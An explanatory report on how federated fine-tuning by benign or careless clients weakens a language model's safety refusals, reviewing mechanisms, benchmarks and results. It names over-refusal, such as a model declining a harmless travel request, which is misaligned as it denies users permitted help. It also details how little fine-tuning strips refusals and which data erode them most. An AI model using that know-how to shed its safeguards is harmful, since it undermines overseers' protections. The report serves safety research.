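# How federated fine-tuning by well-meaning clients weakens a language model's safety training

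## What is federated fine-tuning, and what counts as a loss of safety?

Federated fine-tuning lets several organisations or devices adapt one shared language model without pooling their data. A language model produces text by predicting one fragment of a word after another, using billions of numbers called weights. Fine-tuning changes those weights by training a finished model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Ordinarily one company gathers the examples and trains the model in one place. In the federated version, each party, known as a client, trains on its own examples and sends only the resulting change in the weights to a server, which averages the changes and sends the new model out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for phones, where typed messages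 and photographs are often too private or too bulky to upload.

Most chat models have also been trained to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. Later fine-tuning can undo part of this training. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), in its survey of earlier work, notes that centralised experiments have found this even with harmless training data. In a federation, nobody can read all the training data. Any loss of safety also reaches every client, because the server sends the combined model back to all of them, as Noh and Baek point out in *Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI* (2025).

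### One round with ten hospitals

Suppose ten hospitals want a model that picks out drugs, tests and diagnoses from doctors' notes, but privacy rules keep the notes inside each hospital. In *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights. They trained it across two and then three collections of clinical notes, and used a smaller model to simulate up to ten hospitals by splitting the notes at random. Hospitals have a clear reason to want such a system, since on one collection the score for finding medical terms rose from 0.345 without fine-tuning to 0.850 with the team's best federated method. The team evaluated accuracy, resource use and privacy, but did not test whether the model refuses harmful requests.

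A round begins when the server sends the current model to the participating hospitals. Each hospital trains it on its own notes and returns an update, the difference between the weights it received and the weights it ended with. The server combines the updates into the aggregated model, which it sends out in the next round. Under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, the server can recover only the sum of the updates. In *OpenFedLLM*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran up to 200 rounds, in some cases with only two of twenty clients taking part in each. Several of the safety experiments use their software.

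The standard rule for combining is FedAvg, short for federated averaging, which also comes from McMahan and colleagues. It weights each client by its amount of data:

w_new = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

Here w_k stands for client k's weights after local training, n_k for its number of training examples, and n for the total across the clients in that round. Suppose three of the ten hospitals take part, with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 notes, and one weight is 0.50 when the server sends out the model. After local training, it is 0.60 at the hospital with 1,000 notes, 0.50 at the one with 3,000 and 0.40 at the one with 6,000. The server computes 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.45. Averaging the updates (+0.10, 0 and −0.10) with the same shares gives −0.05, and adding that to 0.50 also gives 0.45.

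The hospital with the most data has the most influence on the result. The formula uses only the amount of data, so a thousand notes with harmful passages in them count as much as a thousand clean ones.

Every client in a round starts from the same copy of the model because the starting weights affect whether averaging the clients' models produces a useful one. McMahan and colleagues tested this by averaging two networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. The average performed better than either network when both had started from the same weights, but badly when they had started from different random weights.

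### Why clients send adapters

The full weights of the eight-billion-weight model take up 29.92 GB, and by Li and colleagues' reckoning every site would have to send that much in every round. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, gets round the problem. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving each original weight matrix W₀ alone and adding to it the product of two much smaller matrices:

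W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and m columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and m columns. The rank r is small, often between 4 and 32. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights, while B and A at rank 16 together hold 131,072. Training changes only B and A. B starts at zero, so BA is also zero and the model's behavior is unchanged until training begins.

B and A together form the LoRA adapter. A hospital only needs to send the adapter, since every client already has W₀. In the hospital system, the adapters had 41.9 million weights, 99.48% fewer than the 8.03 billion in the whole model. This reduces the data a hospital sends from 29.92 GB to about 0.16 GB.

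Leaving the original weights W₀ unchanged does not protect the model's safety training. A layer with an adapter computes W₀x + BAx for each input x, so the adapter can alter any behaviour that depends on the layer, including refusals. Subtracting BA restores the starting model, but it also removes everything the clients taught it.

Adapters also make the averaging inexact. Li and colleagues average the B matrices and the A matrices separately, and the product of the two averages differs from the average of the products. This can happen even when each matrix is a single number. If one client returns B = 1 and A = 1, and an equally large client returns B = 3 and A = 3, their changes to the weight are 1 and 9, which average to 5, but the server gets 2 × 2 = 4. The aggregated model is therefore not quite the average of the clients' models, which is one reason to test its safety directly rather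 than infer it from theirs.

### How a model learns to refuse

Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues text well but doesn't reliably do what a user asks. Developers then turn it into an instruct model, usually in two steps, instruction tuning and preference optimisation (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024, *SORRY-Bench*).

Instruction tuning uses pairs of a request and a good response, and training makes each word of the response more probable given the request. Some pairs are safety data, in which the request is harmful and the response declines it. Preference optimisation adds a bad response to each example. *OpenFedLLM*, by Ye and colleagues, gives an example in which the user requests bomb-making instructions, the preferred response apologises and declines, and the other response starts listing steps. Training raises the probability of the preferred response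 relative to the other, and a further term in the formula limits how far the model moves from where it began.

Safety training can also lead a model to refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. In one example from *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), a safety-trained model called SafeLM declined a harmless request about a trip to Japan on the grounds that a Shakespearean style was inappropriate. A high refusal rate on harmful prompts is therefore not enough to call a model good, so *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) pairs its tests on unsafe requests with harmless questions that share their vocabulary.

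### How researchers test refusal

The most common test set in this field is AdvBench, which *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced. Its main part consists of 500 harmful behaviours written as instructions. The tester puts them to the model and counts how many it answers instead of refusing. That share is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = harmful prompts answered / harmful prompts tested

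A model that answers 40 of 500 harmful prompts has an attack success rate of 8%, and a lower rate is safer. The term comes from research on tricking models into compliance. It fits poorly when every client is benign, because testers often make the harmful requests directly, without any attack.

The simplest way to judge whether a model refused a harmful request is to search its response for a stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The rule-based score is the share of responses that contain one, where higher is safer. Xie and colleagues instead classify responses by content, which avoids two errors that phrase matching makes. A response that gives substantial help with the harmful request counts as compliance even if it opens with an apology or an ethical warning, and a response that opens with "Sure" but contains nothing useful counts as a refusal.

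The alternative is a judge model, a second language model that classifies each response. Xie and colleagues checked several judges against more than 7,000 human labels. After fine-tuning, small judges with about seven billion weights reached over 80% agreement with people, comparable with far larger models. That is accurate enough to rank models that differ a lot, but it is less reliable when the gap is two or three points.

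The choice of scoring method can greatly change a model's safety score. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) scored the same models with a phrase match and with MD-Judge, a classifier that rates each answer safe or unsafe. For a model trained with no hostile client on WildChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations, the phrase match rated 79.04% of answers safe and MD-Judge rated 43.27% safe. Presumably many of the answers contained both an apology and harmful material. For a model that the server had repaired with extra safety data, MD-Judge gave the higher score, 84.23% compared with 77.31% for the phrase match. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same method. Even then, AdvBench covers only one way of asking, since all its prompts are commands, and a model may treat the same request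 differently when a user phrases it as a question.

### Harmless, unaware and hostile clients

A hospital might train a model on ordinary clinical notes with the drugs and diagnoses labeled. The notes contain nothing harmful, and the hospital means no harm. If the model becomes less safe after training on such notes, the cause must be the training itself.

A second hospital adds several years of messages from its patient helpline and does not notice that a few of them explain how to misuse a prescription drug. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FedDetox*, call such clients "unaware" and the result unintended data poisoning. They treat each client's data as a mixture of clean and toxic examples, and trace the toxic ones to sources such as unfiltered web text and private chat logs. A developer can also produce them during ordinary work, by debugging vulnerable code. Noh and Baek describe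 a source that is harder to notice. Someone asks a chatbot whether it is a good time to buy a company's shares, and the chatbot recommends them warmly without mentioning any risk. If the exchange becomes training data, the client has stored a bad example even though nobody asked for anything improper.

A hostile client trains on harmful text on purpose. Most federated safety research studies hostile clients, and this report uses that work only for its control runs without hostile clients and for defences that would also help against carelessness. The report is about benign clients, which include both the hospital with clean notes and the one with the unread helpline messages.

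Averaging works the same way whatever a client intends, though, and the experiments on unaware clients use a lot of harmful text. Zhu and colleagues made 40% of their training data harmful, and Noh and Baek made 30% harmful at every client. The attack experiments of Ye and colleagues also used 30% overall, but all of it was held by three of ten equally large clients, which had no other data. A server that could identify those three could drop them, but dropping clients doesn't help when every client holds some of the harmful text. A client is also unlikely to overlook harmful text that makes up 30 or 40% of its data, so these results probably show close to the worst that carelessness could do. A hospital with a few bad helpline messages should expect a smaller loss of safety.

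### Why the starting model matters

Safety erosion is a fall in refusals compared with the model that training started from, so measuring it requires a starting score. Noh and Baek began with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose rule-based score on AdvBench was 99.6%. After 50 rounds of FedAvg among 20 clients, the score had fallen to 72.5%.

It is less certain how much of that fall is real compliance, because the remaining 70% of the training data, which was acceptable responses to sensitive questions, may have taught the model to refuse in words that a phrase match misses. The training also damaged more than the model's safety, as its score for general helpfulness fell from 6.8 to 2.7 out of 10.

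In the harmlessness experiment in *OpenFedLLM*, Ye and colleagues instead started with an "uncensored" model, which could follow instructions but had no safety training. It refused 15.58% of the AdvBench prompts. Federated preference training on data that included comparisons of harmful and harmless responses raised the refusal rate to 39.04%. This was an improvement for that model, although a similar score would be a severe loss of safety for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

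The WildChat run does not fit neatly into either category. It started from the base model Llama2-7B, and Ye and colleagues class WildChat as a safety-aligned dataset, so the final score mostly reflects refusals that the model learned from the clients' chat logs. If the logs had contained no refusals, the score would have been lower, but that would have been a failure to learn refusals rather than a loss of them.

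This contrast between base and instruct models is clear only for older base models, because some recent ones already have safety behavior that fine-tuning could weaken. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that three recent base models refused 97.5% (Qwen), 47.5% (LLaMA) and 29.5% (Ministral) of 200 direct harmful requests before any instruction tuning. Developers now filter pretraining text or add safety examples to it, which would explain the high figures. *Beyond Safe Data* reports a direct test in which adding passages of safety reflection to the pretraining data lowered the attack success rate of a base model from 9.89% to as little as 1.01%.

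Some instruct models, however, have little safety to lose. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 as released complied with about 70% of clearly harmful prompts, so even fine-tuning that eliminated its refusals could lower its refusal rate by only about 30 points. A model's measured refusal rate before fine-tuning is a better guide to how much safety it can lose than the "instruct" label. When a study starts with an older base model and reports only a final score, that score can show how much safety the model learned from the clients' data, but not how much it lost through their training.

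## Why can training on harmless data weaken refusals?

The evidence in this section comes from centralised fine-tuning. It is relevant to federated fine-tuning because each client runs the same kind of training on its own data before the server averages the results.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on public datasets that developers use to make models more helpful. Alpaca contains machine-written instructions and answers, Dolly contains examples written by Databricks employees, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images. To imitate a developer who takes no precautions, the team first removed examples containing safety-related phrases, 1,902 from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly. They then trained each model on the data for one full pass (one epoch), using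 the officially recommended settings for Llama.

To measure the effect, the team gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after training, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The figures below are the share of answers with the worst grade.

| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7b-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | about 50,000 | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Dolly | 14,624 | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |
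| LLaVA-Instruct | 80,000 | 0% → 18.8% | not applicable |

Harmless data did much less damage than harmful data. After training on 100 deliberately harmful examples, the shares were 80.0% for Llama and 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The damage was also uneven, and requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected. Further training on Alpaca did not increase the damage. Llama's share was 16.7% after three epochs and 13.0% after five, perhaps because the model was getting worse at answering requests of any kind.

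Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training, or that learning to be helpful might conflict with learning to refuse. Their experiments did not distinguish between these explanations, and later researchers have proposed several more specific mechanisms.

### Refusals rest on a few opening words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token depends on the ones before it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. In the paper's tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses to 96.1% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

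The opening words of a refusal strongly affect what the model writes next. The base version of the model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue, the figure fell to 2.1%. People who write such an apology rarely then do what they have just declined to do, and the base model presumably learned this pattern from ordinary text. Safety training can therefore succeed by making an apology likely at the start, without changing much else.

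To see whether it does, the team compared the base and chat models token by token along a set of harmful answers. At each position they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)]

Here p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model assign to t as the next token, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The result is zero when the two models agree. It was much larger over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

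Fine-tuning also changes the opening of a response most. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps (adjustments of the weights), and the first tokens shifted furthest. They argue that the same weakness probably explains the damage from harmless data. This is plausible because answers to harmless requests almost never open with an apology, so training on thousands of them makes direct openings more likely in general. Harmless data would probably take more than six steps to have this effect.

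Newer models may be less vulnerable. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow in this sense. But *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before they answer, reports that on safety data these models still diverge strongly from the base model well beyond the first tokens. If their refusals depend less on the opening of the response, results from Llama-2 may overstate how easily fine-tuning removes them.

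### Harm registers inside the model, but no refusal follows

A request passes through the model's layers before the model produces its first token. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that safety training teaches the model a route through these layers, from its internal representation of a harmful request to a refusal. They also propose that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the end of that route but leaves the representation intact.

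They set out to explain a severe loss of refusals. Training all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 Alpaca examples for five epochs, about 25 steps, raised its attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. A version of the Llama model trained on about 10,000 further refusals started at 0% and still reached 59.6%.

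The team used a technique called the logit lens, which converts the model's state after each layer into scores for possible next tokens. In the safe model, the scores for refusal words grew through the later layers and overtook the scores for words that begin an answer. After fine-tuning, the refusal scores still grew, but the scores for answering grew earlier and ended higher. This growth in refusal scores is the most direct evidence that the model had kept some of its safety training.

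Two of the paper's other tests are weaker evidence than they seem. In one, the researchers copied the final layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. But the final state determines the next token almost completely, so copying it would transfer nearly any behaviour, wherever in the model the damage lay. In the other, they measured how sensitive the probability of a refusal is to small changes in the weights. In one part of the last layer, this sensitivity had risen 11.2-fold, while the same measure rose only about 1.2-fold for science questions. This fits the theory, but the measure uses the slope of the log-probability of a refusal, which tends to grow as the refusal becomes less likely, so the increase may partly result from the loss of refusals.

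Refusals also came back easily. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Starting each response with a fixed apology, without changing the weights, cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with the most safety training. The apology result does not show that safety training survived, because Qi and colleagues got the same effect in 2024 from a base model that never had any. The recovery with ten examples is better evidence that it survived, provided that the repaired model still answers harmless requests. In *Safety Offset Learning*, a model trained only on refusals refused every harmful request in the test, but also 66.5% of ordinary ones. Guo and colleagues report mostly stable scores on multiple-choice tests, which would not show whether a model refuses ordinary requests.

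*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* supports the general idea in a different way. It finds that, on harmful content, fine-tuned models respond to weight changes much as they did before fine-tuning, and concludes that fine-tuning displaces safety behaviour without erasing it.

### The weights drift over many steps

Guo and colleagues mostly compare a model before and after training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed the weights in between. They first trained a copy of the model on harmful answers and subtracted the starting weights from the result, which gave them a "danger direction" V. Moving the weights along V made the model less safe, as expected. They found a safety direction in the same way, using training that favours safe answers. Then they fine-tuned the original model on harmless data and calculated how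 far it had moved along each direction by step t:

p(t) = (θ_t − θ_0) · V / ‖V‖

θ_0 and θ_t are the weights at the start and after t steps, and ‖V‖ is the length of V. With only two weights and V = (3, 4), a model that had moved by (1, 2) would have gone (1×3 + 2×4) / 5 = 2.2 units in the danger direction.

The main run trained Qwen3-8B with a LoRA adapter on 5,000 Dolly examples. The weights kept moving in the danger direction throughout training but barely moved in the safety direction. Over the first 6 units of this drift, the model's score from an automatic safety grader fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. The weights drifted the same way in all six combinations of three models and two datasets, although Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca lost safety at a steadier rate. More data increased both the drift and the loss of safety. With 3,000 Alpaca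 examples, Qwen3-8B ended about 8 units along the danger direction with a safety score of 3.8, and with 50,000 it ended about 12 units along with a score of −0.3.

The slight weakening of refusals followed by a collapse fits an older idea that a safe model's weights lie in a "safety basin". Changing the weights within this region has little effect on refusals, but refusals fail once the weights move outside it.

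The direction in which training moves a model's weights may matter less than how far it moves them. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) added random noise to a model's weights, which pushes them in no particular direction. At a certain level of noise, the model no longer refused, while its general performance was declining only slowly. So refusals are more fragile than most other abilities, and a large enough change to the weights in almost any direction can break them.

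A model's weights can also move somewhat in a harmful direction without making the model much less safe. In *Safety Offset Learning*, training on ordinary Alpaca data moved one group of weights in partly the same direction as training on two harmful datasets. The cosine similarities were 0.29 and 0.11, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Yet the Alpaca data hardly affected safety. Part of what Wang and colleagues call danger may just be the effect of training a model to answer whatever it receives.

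### Forgetting, and whether some examples are to blame

Neural networks often lose an old skill when they train on a new one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat refusing as the old skill. They safety-trained the base model LLaMA2-7B on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on one of three tasks. The attack success rate, averaged over three test sets, was 66.0% after maths problems, 46.4% after Python programming and 6.2% after labelling film reviews as positive or negative.

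Methods designed to prevent forgetting lowered the rate, as expected if forgetting is the cause. Replaying a small store of safety examples during training, together with the safe model's original scores for them, reduced the rate after maths training from 66.0% to 0.5%, though the share of maths problems solved also fell, from 24.8% to 22%. Another method kept the model's last internal state on the maths problems close to that of the safe model. It cut the rate to 2.7% without any safety examples, which fits Guo and colleagues' view that the damage lies late in the computation. Penalising changes to weights that mattered for safety was much less effective, leaving the rate at 44.8%.

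These results show that the loss is preventable, but they do not show that forgetting causes it, because reminders to refuse should help under any of the explanations. The starting model had also received far less safety training than a commercial one. When *Safety Offset Learning* fine-tuned a released Llama model on 1,000 problems from the same maths dataset, only 3% of the model's responses to harmful requests lacked a refusal phrase. The scoring methods, models and lengths of training differed, but the wide gap between 3% and 66.0% suggests that the higher figure partly reflects the starting model's limited safety training.

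Perhaps only some of the harmless examples weaken refusals. Training follows each example's gradient, the change in the weights that would most quickly improve the model's answer to that example. This gradient can point against the one that would strengthen refusals, and earlier researchers attributed the loss of safety to a minority of examples for which this conflict is strong.

Guo and colleagues tested this by comparing the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict to 100 random ones. They measured conflict with two published methods on three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

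| Version of the model | Least conflict, method 1 | Least conflict, method 2 | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 52.7% | 66.7% | 76.2% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 54.2% | 61.8% | 83.0% |
| About 10,000 extra safety examples | 54.6% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

In five of the six comparisons, the low-conflict examples gave an attack success rate 9 to 29 points lower, a larger difference than the word "comparable" in the paper's introduction implies. Conflict makes the damage worse, but removing the worst examples does not prevent it, since the rate never fell below 52%.

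One of the methods that Alssum and colleagues tried complicates this. At every step it compares the training gradient g with the gradient s from stored safety examples. If the two conflict, meaning that g · s is negative, it takes out the conflicting part:

g_new = g − (g · s / ‖s‖²) s

This cut the attack success rate after maths training from 66.0% to 0.9%, which suggests that conflict accounts for nearly all of the loss. The most likely explanation for the difference between the two results is that conflict develops during training. Guo and colleagues ranked examples once and then trained on them for many steps, and an example that conflicts little at first may conflict more after the weights have changed. Even the examples ranked as least conflicting may also have conflicted somewhat from the start. For a client, removing a few suspicious examples before training is therefore unlikely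 to be enough.

### Which harmless data are riskiest

The riskiest harmless examples seem to be those that pair requests the model would initially refuse with ordinary helpful answers. They train the model to answer where it used to decline, and that habit can spread to requests it should decline. *Safety Offset Learning* tested this with four datasets that had the same answers but differently worded requests. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests. After training on each dataset, its average harmfulness on AdvBench, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively. Training on the original requests gave 1.00.

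Llama Guard, a content filter for harmful text, flagged none of the examples in the paper's main dataset of this type. The researchers designed the requests to trigger refusals, so real data would normally contain far fewer of them. Some clients could still hold a fair number. A poisons helpline, for instance, has good reason to train a model to say how much of a medicine is dangerous, which a cautious model might refuse to do before fine-tuning. Any organisation that fine-tunes a model because it refuses too much could hold such requests too.

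The kind of task also seems to matter. In experiments by Alssum and colleagues, training a model on maths or programming damaged its safety far more than training it to label film reviews. This may be because maths and programming require long answers rather than short labels, although they did not test this. If so, a model that a hospital trains to label drugs and diagnoses might lose less safety than one it trains to answer patients' questions.

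Even within one dataset, some harmless examples weaken refusals much more than others. Wang and colleagues scored each example by how much further a single training step on it would move the model in the danger direction than in the safety direction. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B on groups of 1,000 Dolly examples, ordered by that score. The attack success rate was 71.3% for the highest-scoring group and 2.6% for the lowest, compared with 79.8% and 4.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used a learning rate ten times higher than in their drift experiments to bring out the differences, so the ranking is more informative than the absolute rates.

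Fine-tuning on some datasets barely weakens refusals. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 50,000 examples from ORCA, a set of instructions with detailed explanations, and measured an attack success rate of 0.19%. With Alpaca, the rate was 18.46%. ORCA was slightly more similar to a safety dataset than Alpaca was, but both similarities were so low that the team doubted they could explain the difference.

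### How much comes from poor training settings

Kim and colleagues argue that much of the reported damage is avoidable. The settings that mattered in their experiments with Llama-2-7B-Chat were the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, and the batch size, which is the number of examples averaged for each step. High learning rates and small batches produce large, erratic steps. Better settings reduced the attack success rate from 15.96% to 4.62% after training on Dolly, and from 18.46% to 8.08% after Alpaca. General performance, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose from 4.46 to 4.89 for Dolly and fell from 4.98 to 4.67 for Alpaca.

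Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that smaller batches and higher learning rates led to more harmful answers. Llama trained on the Alpaca dataset with the recommended learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 128 gave harmful answers in 16.1% of tests. Cutting the batch size to 16 raised that to 23.6%, raising the learning rate to 0.00005 instead gave 34.2%, and doing both gave 46.4%. One pass through 50,000 examples takes about 3,100 steps with batches of 16 but only 390 with batches of 128, so part of the batch effect may come from the extra steps.

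This casts doubt on the collapse after 100 examples. Guo and colleagues trained all the weights for five epochs, using the higher learning rate and batches of 20. Their Llama model lost general ability as well as its refusals. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A developer who checked the model's general ability would probably have rejected it.

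Results for LoRA matter most here because federated clients usually train adapters. The table compares the two kinds of training on the same data, both starting from a Llama model.

| Experiment | All weights | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues (2023), 50,000 Alpaca examples | 16.1% | 25.2% |
| Kim and colleagues, Dolly | 16.0% | 3.7% |
| Guo and colleagues, 100 Alpaca examples | 75.4% | 2.4% |
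| Guo and colleagues, 5,000 Alpaca examples | 71.2% | 44.8% |

LoRA looks worse than full training at preserving refusals only in the 2023 experiment, where the LoRA run had a learning rate five times higher and batches an eighth of the size. In the other comparisons it helps, especially when training is short. The last row is the best evidence that training settings don't fully explain why refusals weaken. After 5,000 examples with LoRA, the model still scored 65.3% on MMLU, so an ordinary check of its abilities would have found little wrong, yet it answered nearly half of the harmful requests. The LoRA learning rate of 0.0002 was fairly high, though, and a lower one might have preserved more refusals.

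Even good settings leave some of the damage. Kim and colleagues' best settings lowered attack success rates from 63.5% to 13.3% for a small Qwen model and from 49.0% to 18.3% for Microsoft's Phi-3. The tuned models also did worse on harmless requests that resemble attempts to trick a model. The Qwen model's score on these fell from 88.6 to 80.0, so some of the improvement may be over-refusal. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how much safety and new ability a model can have at once, which depend partly on how similar the new data are to the safety data. If these limits hold, better settings can bring a model closer to them but not past them.

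### What this predicts for many clients training briefly

Most of these accounts describe different aspects of the same process. Training on harmless answers moves the weights by an amount that depends on the settings and the data, and the data contains nothing that would move them back. Refusals fail early because they depend on a narrow part of the model's late computation, which decides the opening words. The accounts disagree on whether the damage comes from movement in a particular direction or from movement in general, which matters a great deal for a federation.

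Suppose each client's update has a part shared by all clients and a part specific to its own data. Averaging leaves the shared part unchanged. If the specific parts are independent and about equally large, averaging over n clients shrinks them by a factor of √n, so with ten clients about 32% of their size remains. If refusals fail because the weights move randomly, as in the noise experiment, a federation should lose less safety than a single client training alone, but if they fail because harmless datasets all push the weights the same way, averaging should give little protection. Wang and colleagues' results favour the second explanation, since training on either Alpaca or Dolly moved all three models in the danger direction.

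Brief local training would limit how far the model's weights move in one round, but each round starts where the last one ended. Ten steps per round over 200 rounds adds up to 2,000 steps. If safety declines slowly at first and then collapses, every client could test its model in the early rounds and find nothing alarming, so an early test would be poor evidence about the final model.

If forgetting is the cause, a client whose data happen to include refusals would also help preserve them for everyone. If gradient conflict were the main cause, most of the damage would come from a few clients with unusual data, and leaving them out would largely solve the problem. That is unlikely, because Guo and colleagues' low-conflict examples still pushed the attack success rate above 50%. The training settings are the easiest of these factors for a server to control, since it can prescribe a learning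 rate and batch size to every client. But Kim and colleagues found their best settings by trial and error, and a client with only a few hundred examples has less room to use large batches.

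## How much safety is lost when every client is benign?

Nobody has published a reliable figure for this loss. Several teams have trained a shared model with only benign clients and then tested how often it refuses, but most did so as a control in a study of hostile clients. Such a study only has to compare the final models with and without hostile clients, so the teams had little reason to test the model before training. Their results therefore show how safe the model was after benign training, but usually not how much safety it had lost. The few figures with a starting score suggest a loss of about two points at most, but they are indirect and cover only one instruct model trained on exam questions and maths problems.

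### Final scores after training on chat logs

Two teams have used nearly the same set-up. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye and colleagues started with Llama2-7B, gave ten clients 500 examples each and ran 100 rounds. In each round, the server picked three clients at random, and each trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter for ten steps of 16 examples each. The learning rate started at 0.00005 and fell over the rounds.

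The clients do a lot of training on little data. An average client takes part in 30 rounds and processes 4,800 examples, so it goes through its own 500 almost ten times. Together, the clients process 48,000 examples, close to the number in the single pass through Alpaca in the centralised experiments of Qi and colleagues (2023), but with a tenth as many different examples.

The clients' data came from LMSYS-Chat and WildChat, two large collections of conversations between real users and chatbots. In another run, each client held 250 LMSYS-Chat conversations and 250 programming exercises from the CodeAlpaca dataset. The team also trained a second model, Mistral-7B, on LMSYS-Chat. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) repeated the chat-log runs with the newer Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using smaller adapters and shorter texts. Both teams tested the final models on AdvBench, where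 a higher score means a safer model.

| Model | Clients' data | Rule-based score | MD-Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | LMSYS-Chat | 82.88 | 66.15 |
| Llama2-7B | WildChat | 79.04 | 43.27 |
| Llama2-7B | half LMSYS-Chat, half code | 60.00 | 42.12 |
| Mistral-7B | LMSYS-Chat | 89.81 | not reported |
| Llama3.1-8B | LMSYS-Chat | 90.77 and 90.58 | 75.77 and 75.77 |
| Llama3.1-8B | WildChat | 84.81 and 82.31 | 53.85 and 52.69 |
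| Qwen2.5-7B | LMSYS-Chat | 97.69 and 97.50 | 96.15 and 96.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WildChat | 97.31 and 97.69 | 95.00 and 95.77 |

The chat-log scores for Llama2-7B are the same in the 2024 preprint and in the version that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025.

Tao and colleagues give two results for each all-benign run because they paired each set of chat logs with two sources of hostile data. Without hostile clients, the two versions have the same set-up, so the differences between them, at most 2.5 points, are presumably due to chance. Ye and colleagues also tried six other rules for combining the updates of benign clients on WildChat. These rules mostly discount unusual updates, so they should make little difference when every client is benign. Across the six rules and FedAvg, phrase-match scores ranged from 77.50 to 80.78 and MD-Judge scores from 40.00 to 46.15. A gap of three points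 on the phrase match, or six on MD-Judge, may therefore be due to chance.

Some gaps in the table are much larger than that. MD-Judge rated both Llama models 22 or 23 points less safe after fine-tuning on WildChat than on LMSYS-Chat. Replacing half of the LMSYS-Chat data with code lowered both of Llama2-7B's safety scores by more than 20 points. The phrase match rated this half-code model 19 points less safe than the WildChat model, but MD-Judge rated them about the same.

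### Did these models lose refusals or learn them?

Llama2-7B is a base model without safety training, so a score of 82.88 probably does not represent a loss of 17 points. In tests by Qi and colleagues (2024), only about 31% of its answers to harmful requests were safe. MD-Judge rated 66% of its answers safe after federated training on LMSYS-Chat. The prompts and judges were different, but a gap this wide suggests that the model learned many of its refusals from the clients' conversations. After training on WildChat, the figure was 43%, which suggests a smaller gain, or possibly none.

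Federated fine-tuning can make a base model safer. Zhu and colleagues tested a small Qwen base model before training and measured an attack success rate of 62.8%. Federated training on clean preference data reduced it to roughly 16%.

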